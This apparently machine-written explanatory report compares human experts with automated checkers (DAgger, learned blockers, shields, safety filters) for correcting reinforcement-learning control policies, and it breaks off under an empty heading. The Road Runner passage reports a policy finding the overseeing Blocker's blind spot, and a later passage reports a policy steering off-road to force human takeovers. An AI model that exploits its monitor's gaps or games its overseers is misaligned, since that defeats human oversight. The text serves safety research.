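# Replacing human experts with automated safety checkers when correcting reinforcement-learning policies: cost, coverage and limits

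## What does it mean to correct a learned control policy?

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for what follows, and gradually shifts towards the actions that scored well. Engineers use this method for control problems such as driving, flying drones and moving robot arms. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that maps the current state of the system to an action and is usually a neural network.

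A policy can perform well on average and still choose a dangerous action in some states. One remedy is a human expert who can recognise the dangerous action, block it and show a better one. Human correction takes a lot of labour and is often too slow, so researchers also build automated *checkers*, components that judge whether a proposed action is safe and may replace it. Whether a checker can stand in for the expert depends on what the expert does, since "correct" can mean more than one thing.

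### A vehicle approaching a wall

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use an example small enough to carry the whole vocabulary. A vehicle drives straight at a fixed obstacle and has to stop in time. Its *state* is a pair of numbers, the distance d to the wall in metres and the speed v in metres per second. Its *action* is the acceleration a, anywhere between zero (coasting) and the hardest braking the vehicle can manage. Let that limit be 5 m/s², half of what Yang and colleagues allow. Every tenth of a second the policy takes in d and v and puts out a value for a, and the state changes by a fixed rule:

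- next d = d − 0.1 × v
- next v = v + 0.1 × a

A *dynamics model* describes how the state changes after each action. For example, if the vehicle is 40 metres out and travelling at 15 m/s, the next state is 38.5 metres at 15 m/s if it coasts, or 38.5 metres at 14.5 m/s if it brakes fully. A *trajectory* is the running record of states and actions.

The *reward* is the score for a single step. Yang and colleagues set it to −a², so coasting scores zero and hard braking scores lower than gentle braking. Training searches for the policy with the highest total reward, counting later steps slightly less than earlier ones. The reward doesn't take the wall into account, so on its own it favours a policy that never brakes. A separate condition covers the wall by requiring that d never fall below zero. A precise statement of what counts as unsafe, like this one, is called a *specification*.

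Not every specification is so strict. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes conditions that must hold at every step from limits on the expected total of some cost. A policy can meet a limit of the second kind while occasionally violating the condition at individual steps. Limits on expected totals are popular in research. Conditions on every step are harder to learn, and engineers often enforce them from outside the policy, with a component that can change the action before the vehicle executes it.

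### Overriding an action and repairing a policy

Suppose the policy coasts for eleven steps, leaving the vehicle 23.5 metres from the wall and still moving at 15 m/s. The policy outputs zero again, which means coast, but an expert in the passenger seat brakes instead. Replacing a single action in this way is an *override*. It saves the vehicle but doesn't change the policy, so the next time the vehicle is at that distance and speed, the policy will coast again and someone will have to override it again. *Policy repair* means changing the policy itself so that it needs fewer overrides, while preserving what it already did well.

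Overriding a policy without repairing it can improve its results considerably. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) froze a robot policy for household tasks and added a supervisor, a vision-language model that interprets camera images and text. When the robot stalled or reached for the wrong object, the supervisor first reworded the instruction and, if that failed, briefly took over the arm. Across 200 simulated scenes, the success rate rose from 57.5% to 70.5%, although the policy still generated about nine tenths of all control steps. The failures were unfinished tasks, and most were not safety failures. Because the policy itself did not change, its success rate would return to 57.5% without the supervisor.

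Overrides and repairs can also support each other. The robot system in *ARMADA* (2025) belongs to a family of methods that call in a person only when failure looks likely and then train on that person's corrections. An override on the vehicle has to arrive within about a tenth of a second, while a repair can run overnight.

### Detecting a bad action and supplying a better one

In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) describes the expert as answering two questions, "Do I agree with the learner's action?" and, if not, "what should have been done instead?" An expert who hits the brake answers both at once, so it is easy to overlook that judging an action and choosing its replacement are separate tasks.

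Many systems only detect failures. Sentinel, a monitor for robot policies in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), measures whether the policy's actions have become erratic and uses a vision-language model to assess whether the robot is still making progress on its task. It raises an alarm but does not determine what the robot should do next. That can be hard to decide, because an arm that has just dropped a block where it can hardly reach it has no option as simple as the vehicle's brake.

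*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between detecting a failure and correcting it. The researchers saved the full simulator state at regular points during a robot policy's runs, then replayed the rest of the run many times from each point. In some replays the policy carried on as before. In others the robot first followed a short fixed script (freeze, let go of any object it was holding, back away) before the policy resumed. Of 66 failed runs, 14 had at least one point from which carrying on had an estimated success rate of one half or better. When the script was also available, 34 did. In the other 32, even a perfectly timed alarm would have led to a response that probably failed. A better script might change these counts, which illustrates the paper's point that an alarm's value depends on which responses are available when it sounds.

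In 48 scenes, the robot failed both with and without Shen and colleagues' supervisor. The supervisor had intervened in 46 of them, but the corrective grasp, the retry, or the handover back to the policy went wrong. Shen and colleagues conclude that supervision "breaks down after it intervenes, not before". They also mention Soddy and colleagues, who could predict another robot policy's failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably helped.

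There is an opposite error, replacing an action that was fine. Shen and colleagues give a simple formula for what it costs. Let b be the share of tasks the policy completes alone, r the share of those successes that survive supervision, and s the share of failures that supervision rescues. The supervised success rate is then

b × r + (1 − b) × s,

and supervision at least breaks even only if r is no lower than 1 − s × (1 − b)/b. In their main test b was 57.5% and s was 43.5%, so the supervisor could have lost almost a third of the policy's own successes before doing net harm. It lost about a tenth. For a policy that succeeds 95% of the time, the same rescue rate demands that about 98% of its successes survive. The better the policy, the less room a corrector has for false alarms.

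### Why the trouble sits in rare states

A policy that has trained for a long time makes most of its mistakes in unfamiliar states. This is partly because training improves average performance, and a state that appears in one run out of ten thousand barely affects the average. The policy also takes longer to learn to handle rare states because it gets less practice in them. For example, a vehicle that nearly always approaches walls at town speed gets far less practice at motorway speed. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the policy stayed safe from only a small set of starting states after 10 rounds of training, and it hit the wall when approaching fast. After 10,000 rounds, that set had grown almost to the largest possible.

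A useful analysis of this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns by copying an expert's recorded actions instead of maximizing a reward. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a policy that errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits. One error can carry it into a state the expert never visited. The recordings don't show what to do there, so the policy is more likely to make another error and move even further from the expert's states. Over T steps, the expected number of errors can grow as T²ε rather than Tε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, T²ε is 10 errors and Tε is 0.1.

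In their experiment with the video game Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The copy sometimes jumped too late and got stuck against the obstacle, because no recording showed how to get free. More recordings of the same expert did not help, since the expert never got stuck.

The remedy of Ross and colleagues is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It lets the learner's own behaviour determine which states the expert labels:

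1. The expert controls the system, and a first policy learns from the recorded states and actions.
2. The policy controls the system, and a log keeps the states it reaches.
3. The expert marks each of those states with the action he or she would have taken there.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, a new policy learns from the whole collection, and the procedure returns to step 2.

A careful driver would never be 23.5 metres from the wall at 15 m/s, so recordings of careful drivers do not include that state. A policy that brakes late reaches it. Under DAgger, the expert then labels the state "full braking", and the next policy has an example to learn from.

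Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track, with a person supplying the correct steering. Plain copying did not improve with more recordings. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds of roughly a thousand labelled images each. In their Mario test, the expert was a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the consequences of every action exactly. The idea of an automated expert is therefore as old as DAgger. However, the planner relied on a perfect model of the game, and no such model exists for real roads.

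In its simplest form, DAgger repairs the policy without overriding it. The expert's label goes into the dataset, but the kart carries out the learner's own action, and during the early rounds it falls off the track. This does no harm in a game, because the program puts the kart back. A common variant gives the expert control for some fraction of the steps, which shrinks from round to round. Santana gives safety as one reason for this, but the switching is random and doesn't depend on whether a wall is near.

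### Undamaged and already doomed

Neither an override nor a label can help the current trajectory once every available action leads to a crash, and that point comes well before the crash itself. If the earlier vehicle, 23.5 metres from the wall, coasts for one more step, it will be undamaged and still 22 metres away, but even full braking will end in a collision. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the more extreme example of a vehicle 2 metres from a wall at 100 km/h. He also describes a small plane that has flown into a branching cave. The plane may have no sequence of manoeuvres that avoids hitting rock, even though it may not be near a rock face yet.

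The robotics paper *Inevitable collision states* defines these as states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the system does next. For the vehicle, a short calculation finds these states, which extend further from the wall as the speed rises. LaValle saw no practical way to identify them accurately for complicated systems.

This makes detection harder. A corrector that compares the present state with the specification finds nothing wrong at 23.5 metres or at 22. The bad action was coasting between those two points, which looked harmless. To catch it, a corrector has to judge an action by the states it leads to.

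### A person, a classifier or a model

A person is the obvious candidate to correct a learned policy. People can often judge where an action will lead without equations or a written definition of danger, and they can usually demonstrate the better action too.

A cheaper candidate is a classifier, a program that learns from a record of the person's interventions to flag actions that person would have stopped. Shen and colleagues mention monitors like this that learn from the interventions of people operating robots remotely. Once trained, a classifier can work without the person's continuous attention. But like the copied Mario player, it learns from examples, so it can only guess where the record has few of them, and the record has the fewest in the rare states where a check is most needed. *ARMADA* adds the practical objection that classifiers trained on past runs need a set of failures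 collected in advance. A classifier also only flags the action, so the replacement action has to come from somewhere else.

The remaining candidate is a checker that uses a dynamics model to compute an action's consequences. For vehicles and robots, this is usually called a *safety filter*. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes its typical parts: a monitor that computes a safety margin for the proposed action, a fallback policy that provides safe actions, and a rule for when and how the fallback steps in. One filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) fits the vehicle almost exactly. Its margin is the room that would be left if the vehicle started braking now, and when the margin gets too small, the filter blends braking into the policy's command.

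Such a filter needs a dynamics model, a specification and a safe action to substitute, but no examples of crashes and no record of what an expert did at 23.5 metres. Its decisions are only as good as the model, the specification and the substitute action. On ice, where the brakes slow the vehicle less than the model assumes, the same calculation would let the vehicle pass the last point at which it could still have stopped in time.

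## Why are human experts costly, and sometimes unusable, as correctors?

A person who corrects a policy has to watch it, even though most of the time there is nothing to correct. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) worked out how much watching that takes. They wanted policies to learn Atari games from scratch without a single *catastrophe*, meaning an outcome that the person in charge would not accept even at the start of training. Their policies are small and old by today's standards, but their way of counting human labour still applies.

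### Four and a half hours at the screen

Two of the researchers served as overseers. The game ran slowly enough for the overseer to check every frame and the action the policy proposed. When that action would have caused a catastrophe, the overseer blocked it and sent a safe action to the game, and the policy received a penalty instead of its reward. A log recorded every frame, the proposed action and the overseer's decision.

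The overseer stopped after about 4.5 hours (four for Pong). A neural network called the Blocker then learned from the log to predict which actions the overseer would have blocked, and it supervised the policy for the next 12 to 24 hours with the game back at normal speed. The Blocker mainly had to recognize bad actions, since the replacement could be as simple as one fixed action that the overseer had specified in advance. To make missed catastrophes unlikely, the researchers let the Blocker stop an action even on weak evidence of danger, which meant it also blocked some harmless ones.

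Nothing in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so Saunders and colleagues chose one outcome per game to treat as forbidden. Without oversight, the policies caused more than 10,000 of these outcomes in each game.

| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
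| Road Runner | The player loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

These outcomes are easier to prevent than many real ones, because a single action just beforehand averts each of them. The overseer needed no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been harder to prevent, since the decisive error often comes hundreds of frames before the ball goes past. The vehicle that coasts too long towards a wall also makes its decisive error before the crash.

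Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them, which would save the labour of oversight. They set penalties in Pong and Road Runner larger than anything the policy could gain. Catastrophes became much rarer but never stopped. In Pong, the probability that a fully trained policy would choose the forbidden action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten. The policy had stopped encountering catastrophes, so continued training gradually erased what it had learned about them (an effect called catastrophic forgetting). It stopped attempting them only when the researchers switched off learning and made it always take its most probable action. Someone or something therefore has to keep watching a policy while it is still learning, even after it appears to have mastered the task.

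### How Road Runner got past the Blocker

The Road Runner result in the table comes from a second attempt. In this game the player flees from a coyote, and dying at the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of Level 1. A policy that hasn't mastered Level 2 earns more points this way than by going on. The first Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, and deaths were rare until the policy found another version after 16 million frames. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably missed this because that position looks unlike any other in the game. The death rate climbed almost to that of a policy with no oversight.

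The reward favoured deaths that the Blocker failed to recognise, so 16 million frames of training amounted to a search for the Blocker's mistakes. This failure is worse than a copied policy's drift into unfamiliar states, which happens by accident.

The researchers then looked for wrong labels in the 20,000 frames the Blocker had learned from, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and trained the Blocker again. The corrected Blocker still let through some deaths, but the average fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The improvement shows how much damage a few mistakes can do when a person labels frames for hours.

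The human's work stayed useful for longer when the danger was simple. Saunders and colleagues used the Pong Blocker to oversee several other policies, including one they had trained to seek out the forbidden zone, and it stopped every attempt to enter. One person's four hours of work could therefore protect any number of later policies for that game.

### The price of one more example

The cost of supervision follows from how rare catastrophes are. Let t be the average time a person needs to judge one observation, and let N be the number of catastrophic actions the Blocker needs as examples. If only one observation in ρ shows such an action, the person has to go through ρ × N observations to collect them all. The total time is

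C = t × ρ × N.

In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. That gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The figure of 166 was so low because an untrained policy enters the forbidden zone very often. After 200,000 frames the policy had mostly learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with a policy at that stage, the same 120 examples for teaching a network to keep the paddle away from the bottom of the screen would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is 111 days without a break, or 333 working days of eight hours.

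A safer policy therefore makes each useful correction take longer to collect. A new example took a little over two minutes of watching with the untrained Pong policy, and would have taken 22 hours with the careful one. For many purposes a careful policy does need less supervision, but the trained Pong policy still attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 games, which is far too often if the catastrophe is a collision.

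Saunders and colleagues put the minimum for t at a tenth of a second, and even at that pace the careful Pong policy would need 14 days of human oversight. N was already small because the danger was so simple. One can lower the third factor, ρ, by deliberately seeking out catastrophes, for example with a policy trained in simulation to cause them, but doing this on a real road would defeat the purpose of oversight. The researchers also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player can die by walking off a ledge. Policies of the time might have needed 100 million frames just to reach every room with a ledge, and overseeing them would have taken at least a year. A model-based checker avoids this human labor, but someone has to pay for the model.

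Later work needed far less human time, partly because it required less input from people. In Li, Peng and Zhou's *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022), a person sat at a steering wheel and supervised a driving policy in a simulator, taking over whenever danger approached. Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, and the person drove for 8,316 of those steps. On roads not used in training, the policy reached its destination in 83% of runs. The closest competing method without a human succeeded in 82% of runs, but it trained for a million steps and committed about 2,770 safety violations during training, compared with 30 under human supervision.

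So an hour of expert time can make training much safer. However, once the person had left, the policy still averaged 0.79 collisions per test run, about as many as that competitor, while the human driver averaged 0.16. Saunders and colleagues' figure of 111 days comes from trying to prevent the last rare catastrophes.

### Too fast, or too quiet

The time a person needs to judge an observation also delays the correction. If the passenger in the vehicle from the earlier example needed the same 0.8 seconds before braking, the vehicle would travel another 12 metres at 15 m/s. The passenger would have to start judging at 35.5 metres instead of 23.5, so the delay shrinks the set of states from which a person can still correct the policy. Saunders and colleagues ruled out inherently fast tasks for this reason. They could slow down Pong, but no one can do the same to a physical event such as a skid.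 Even in software, slowing the environment can make training impractically long.

Delay also makes it harder to tell which action the person was correcting. Li and colleagues noticed that people often stepped in a moment after the faulty action. By then, the policy might already be doing the right thing, so a fixed penalty for every takeover could punish a correct action. A policy trained with such a penalty never left its starting point. The researchers got better results by scaling the penalty to the difference between the policy's action and the person's. A policy that is already braking when the person brakes then receives almost no penalty.

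The opposite difficulty is that the overseer rarely has anything to correct. If there is one catastrophe per 100,000 observations and each observation takes 0.8 seconds, an overseer would wait an average of 22 hours for the next catastrophe and would have to be alert when it came. Neither experiment measured how attention declines over a shift. To limit fatigue, Li and colleagues gave participants at least three hours of rest after each session of about an hour, and they warn that an exhausted expert gives wrong or late corrections.

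Robotaxi companies have responded by not asking people to watch the cars continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one assistant for about 43 cars, counting parked ones. A car sends the assistants a question when it is unsure, and its software may accept or reject the answer. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that the fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 vehicles by October, so the ratio may have changed.

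The February figures also limit how much help the average ride can receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, including the time assistants spend waiting for questions. The true amount of help is unknown. When US Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their assistants step in, all seven refused to answer, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

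Even an attentive remote assistant could hardly react to an emergency in time. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A round trip to a centre abroad therefore takes half a second, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres, and the person also needs time to think. Other companies reported average delays between 100 and 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 at one of them. Several have designed their cars to pull over if they can't reach an assistant in time. The car's own software therefore has to handle emergencies such as braking for a pedestrian, while the assistant answers less urgent questions.

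People also get those questions wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. All seven companies had said that their cars would disregard dangerous advice.

### Asking less often

The main alternative to replacing the expert is to call on them only when they are needed. Saunders and colleagues suggested letting the overseer take breaks while the policy is far from danger or in situations covered by the Blocker's training. They added that the system that decides when to call the overseer must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, because no human will be watching during the breaks.

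Several extensions of DAgger, the labelling method of Ross and colleagues, include this kind of gate. SafeDAgger trains a second network to predict when the learner's action would differ too much from the expert's. LazyDAgger adds separate thresholds for calling the expert and for returning control to the learner, so that control doesn't switch rapidly between them. Both gates are learned from examples and can be wrong in unfamiliar states.

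Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, replaced the learned gate with a geometric one. The procedure has four steps:

1. The expert performs the task many times.
2. A program computes a *reach-tube* from these runs. For every moment after the start, the tube contains a region, shaped like a stretched ball, that should enclose the states the expert could be in at that moment.
3. The learner controls the system while its state is well inside the tube. When the state gets too close to the edge, the expert takes over and keeps control until the state is back near the centre.
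4. The expert's actions join the training data, and the learner trains again.

For the vehicle, the tube would consist of pairs of distance and speed. A learner travelling at 15 m/s when it is 23.5 metres from the wall would be outside the tube, so the expert would have taken over earlier. The learner may act differently from the expert as long as it stays in familiar states.

Lemmel and colleagues tested the method on simulated bodies that have to balance or run. They counted how often control switched between the learner and the expert before the learner could solve the task alone. They compared this count with those for LazyDAgger and for EnsembleDAgger, which calls the expert when several copies of the learner disagree.

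| Task | Handovers, LazyDAgger | Handovers, EnsembleDAgger | Handovers, TubeDAgger | Final reward, LazyDAgger | Final reward, TubeDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" | 242 | 220 | 187 | 8,013 | 7,740 |
| "Half-cheetah" runner | 536 | 109 | 84 | 10,197 | 9,135 |
| Double pendulum | 2,327 | 0 | 0 | 8,651 | 9,360 |
| Single pendulum | 1,426 | 284 | 32 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The paper describes this as fewer handovers for the same reward, which is a little generous because TubeDAgger's reward was lower than LazyDAgger's on two of the four tasks. The size of the saving is also uncertain. A second set of counts in the appendix gives 10 handovers for the ant instead of 187, though TubeDAgger still has the fewest on all four tasks. The expert was another trained policy, which never tires and responds immediately, so the counts are a proxy for a person's workload.

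The tube also has weaknesses. It sets a region for each moment in time, so a vehicle that waited ten seconds at a red light would be compared with the wrong region. If the tube is too narrow, the expert does nearly everything and the method becomes plain copying, while a tube that is too wide ends training early with a mediocre policy. Most importantly, the tube describes where the expert usually goes, so states outside it may be safe, and whether everything inside it is safe depends on the expert. An optional check can compare the tube with known unsafe states.

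Fewer interventions can also mean a worse policy. When Li and colleagues asked participants to intervene rarely, with a long stretch of driving each time, the policy's success rate was 40%, against 83% with frequent short interventions. This was a single run, because human time was scarce. In another run, they removed the penalty that discouraged the policy from causing takeovers, and it learned to drive straight for the edge of the road to make the person take the wheel.

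### What a learner can guarantee by asking

There are mathematical results on whether a learner can ask rarely and still be safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider a learner that faces T situations one after another. In each, it either picks an action or asks a *mentor*, an expert with a fixed policy, who supplies the action. Every action has a payoff between 0 and 1, the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs of all T steps gives the probability of getting through the whole run. The learner's *regret* is its shortfall against the mentor:

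regret = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the learner's payoffs).

The learner never sees the payoffs. This is realistic, since a driver finds out whether a crash happened but not how likely it was. Plaut and colleagues instead assume that experience carries over between similar situations. If the learner copies what the mentor did in another situation, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's correct action in the current one by at most a fixed number L times the distance between the two situations.

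Their first theorem covers any learner whose share of steps spent asking questions falls towards zero as the number of steps, T, grows. In the worst case, the learner's expected regret approaches 1, which means that it is almost certain to fail to avoid a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The proof uses an environment where an expert's answer about one situation applies only to those close to it. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into many equal sections. In each section one of two actions is right, and a separate coin toss decides which. With 10,000 sections, a million steps and L = 1, a wrong action has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A learner that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored, where it has to guess and is wrong about half the time. Over a million steps it makes hundreds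 of thousands of mistakes, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is roughly e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

Real experts usually behave more regularly than a mentor whose action in each section is decided by a coin toss. The second theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One standard measure of complexity is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible assignment of two actions. The class "brake when closer than some distance" has VC dimension 1, because no such rule brakes at the farther of two distances and coasts at the nearer one. In the coin-toss world, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

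If the VC dimension is finite and the situations don't cluster too heavily on a few points, there is a learner whose regret and share of questions both go to zero as T grows. Under a stricter measure of complexity, the condition on clustering is unnecessary. The learner keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that contradict the mentor. It asks the mentor at random times, and also whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the learner is about to take. The weighting limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one.

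*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to learners that must also earn a high reward, in worlds where some errors are permanent and nobody resets the system. Such a task can be hopeless without help. If one of two untried actions leads to lasting success and the other to lasting failure, the learner cannot find out which is which without risking lasting failure. With a mentor and the same kind of assumptions, the learner's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help again goes to zero.

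The share of steps on which the learner asks a question may fall to zero very slowly, however. For avoiding catastrophe, the 2025 paper bounds the number of questions in a run of T steps by a multiple of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of quantities that describe a situation. With two quantities, such as distance and speed, the bound on that share falls as T^(−1/6), so halving it takes a run 64 times as long. With ten quantities, it takes a run about four million times as long. These are worst-case bounds, and a learner may do much better in practice. But a robot's camera image contains many thousands of numbers, so the number of questions depends heavily on finding a compact description in which similar situations are close together.

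Two further assumptions matter for human experts. The mentor must be good, since regret only compares the learner with the mentor. Plaut and colleagues remark that it may be better to avoid applications for which no nearly always safe mentor exists. The mentor's action must also arrive within the step in which the learner asks. The theorems limit the number of questions but not the mentor's reaction time, so a learner could satisfy them and still hit the wall before the passenger responded.

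### Making a few corrections go further

Another way to save labour is to learn more from each correction. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), by Singh, Caniot and colleagues, a humanoid robot had to stack trays, insert a marker into a narrow groove and stack cups. Its policy usually reached the right place and then failed in the last few centimetres. A person used a handheld controller to nudge the arm when needed, in only eight to ten runs per task.

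The researchers left the original policy unchanged and added a small correction on top. The human nudges determined when the correction could act and in which directions. The robot's seven joints can move in seven independent directions, but two or three combinations of these accounted for at least 96% of the squared size of the nudges. Within those limits, the robot practised without a person, and reinforcement learning chose the correction based on whether the task succeeded. Over 36 trials, 12 per task, average success rose from 33.3% to 75.0%. A network that only copied the human nudges succeeded in 11 trials, one fewer than the uncorrected policy, perhaps because a nudge that rescues one run can be the wrong movement in the next.

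The timing of the nudges also mattered. Singh and colleagues first trained a gate on the moments when the person was already correcting. It never switched on in ten runs without a person, because its training data showed the arm only after a human had moved it. A gate trained on the five recorded states before each correction switched on in all ten runs.

For the marker task, the second gate recognised 17 of 36 corrections kept out of its training data. A robot that misses a groove can try again, so the gate is still useful there, but it would fall far short of the condition Saunders and colleagues set for letting the overseer stop watching. Singh and colleagues add that the gate depends on when a particular operator chooses to step in, and another person might have nudged the arm earlier, later or not at all.

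## How does an automated checker judge an action and choose a replacement?

An automated checker has to judge a proposed action by the states it leads to and replace the action if it is unsafe. Four mechanisms do this: a shield identifies every dangerous state in advance, a predictive checker simulates the next few seconds, a value or barrier function gives each state a safety margin, and a learned critic estimates danger from past failures.

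### A game on six cells

For example, a robot might be on a row of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. At each step it moves one cell left or right, except that choosing right in cell 5 leaves it there. Cell 0 is a pit. Cell 1 is ice, and from there the robot slides into the pit whichever action it chooses. The specification is that the robot must never be in cell 0.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield from a specification and a finite model of the environment. The model can be coarse and leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, but it must include everything the real environment might do. A program turns the specification and the model into a game. The agent picks actions, the environment determines what happens next, and the agent loses if it reaches an unsafe state. The *winning region* contains all states from which the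 agent can keep from ever losing, whatever the environment does.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, explains how to find this region by working backwards:

1. Mark the unsafe states as dangerous. Here that is cell 0.
2. Mark every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond by moving it to a dangerous state. This adds cell 1.
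3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new. In cell 2, "left" leads to the ice but "right" leads to cell 3, so cell 2 stays unmarked and the procedure stops.

The winning region is therefore cells 2 to 5. The shield permits an action only if every possible outcome lies in that region, so it forbids "left" in cell 2 and permits everything else. A robot on the ice hasn't yet broken the specification, but it can no longer avoid doing so, like the vehicle 22 metres from the wall.

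Alshiekh and colleagues' example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between one and two litres a second, and up to one litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres three seconds of inflow could fill it to 100. The game has 602 states because each state includes recent valve movements as well as the water level. A shield can therefore enforce rules about the timing of actions as well as places to avoid.

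A shield placed before the policy gives it a list of permitted actions, which in cell 2 contains only "right". A shield placed after the policy lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones, so it also works with a policy that has stopped learning. Alshiekh and colleagues replace an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one, fixed in advance for each situation. If the policy can rank its actions, the shield takes the first safe one in the ranking and uses an action outside the ranking only if all the ranked ones are unsafe. The overview article also suggests picking a safe action similar to the original one.

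Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of these shields. First, the shielded system never violates the specification as long as the environment does only what the model allows. Second, the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything seen so far, that action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

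### When "right" sometimes slips

Now suppose that "right" is unreliable, and with probability 0.1 the robot slips one cell to the left instead. In the game, the environment may choose the slip every time. Cell 2 becomes dangerous, because "left" leads to the ice and "right" might too. Cell 3 then becomes dangerous for the same reason, followed by cells 4 and 5. The winning region is empty, so no shield of this kind exists.

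*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) judges actions by probability instead of by the worst case. It defines the risk of an action as the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking it. The calculation covers a limited number of steps because the probability of a violation over an unlimited run is often 1, as it is here, where the robot will eventually slip several times in a row. Over three steps, including the action itself, the risks are as follows.

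| Cell | Risk of "left" | Risk of "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 |

For example, "left" in cell 3 takes the robot to cell 2. The robot's best move from cell 2 is "right", which has a 0.1 chance of putting it on the ice. From the ice, the third step ends in the pit.

Let val(a) be the risk of action a, and let optval be the lowest risk among all the actions available in that state. The shield permits a if and only if

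δ × val(a) ≤ optval,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0, the shield blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5, it blocks "left" in cell 2, since 0.5 × 1 is more than 0.1, and in cell 3, since 0.5 × 0.1 is more than 0.01. "Right" remains available in both cells, despite its 10% risk in cell 2.

The rule compares risks by their ratio, so it treats cells 2 and 3 alike. "Left" is ten times as risky as "right" in both cells, although it means certain failure in cell 2 and a one-in-ten risk in cell 3. At δ = 0.05, the shield would permit "left" in both cells, including the step onto the ice.

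The overview article instead uses a fixed limit, counting an action as safe if its risk is at most ε. With ε = 0.05, this rule blocks both actions in cell 2, leaving the robot with no allowed action. The relative rule of Jansen and colleagues avoids this problem because it always allows the safest action.

Neither rule limits the total risk of a run. Both assume that the agent will act as safely as possible after the action being judged, but a policy may take another risk at the next step. The overview article gives an example in which the agent must keep its risk below 10% over four steps and can take one risky action without breaking that limit. The shield permits that action at every step because the agent could still be careful afterwards, so a policy can take it four times and break the limit.

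Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man, a game in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase him. They used observed play to estimate how likely a ghost was to turn each way given Pac-Man's position, then calculated risks ten steps ahead. In 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the player won 4% of games without the shield and 84% with it. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the shield raised the win rate only from 1% to 7%, and in the largest maze, with four ghosts, the player never won with or without it. Several ghosts can encircle the player, and looking ten steps ahead was not enough to avoid this for a whole game.

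*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that calculates the same kind of risk during operation, and only for the decisions the agent is about to face, so it doesn't have to cover every state in advance.

### Simulating the next few seconds

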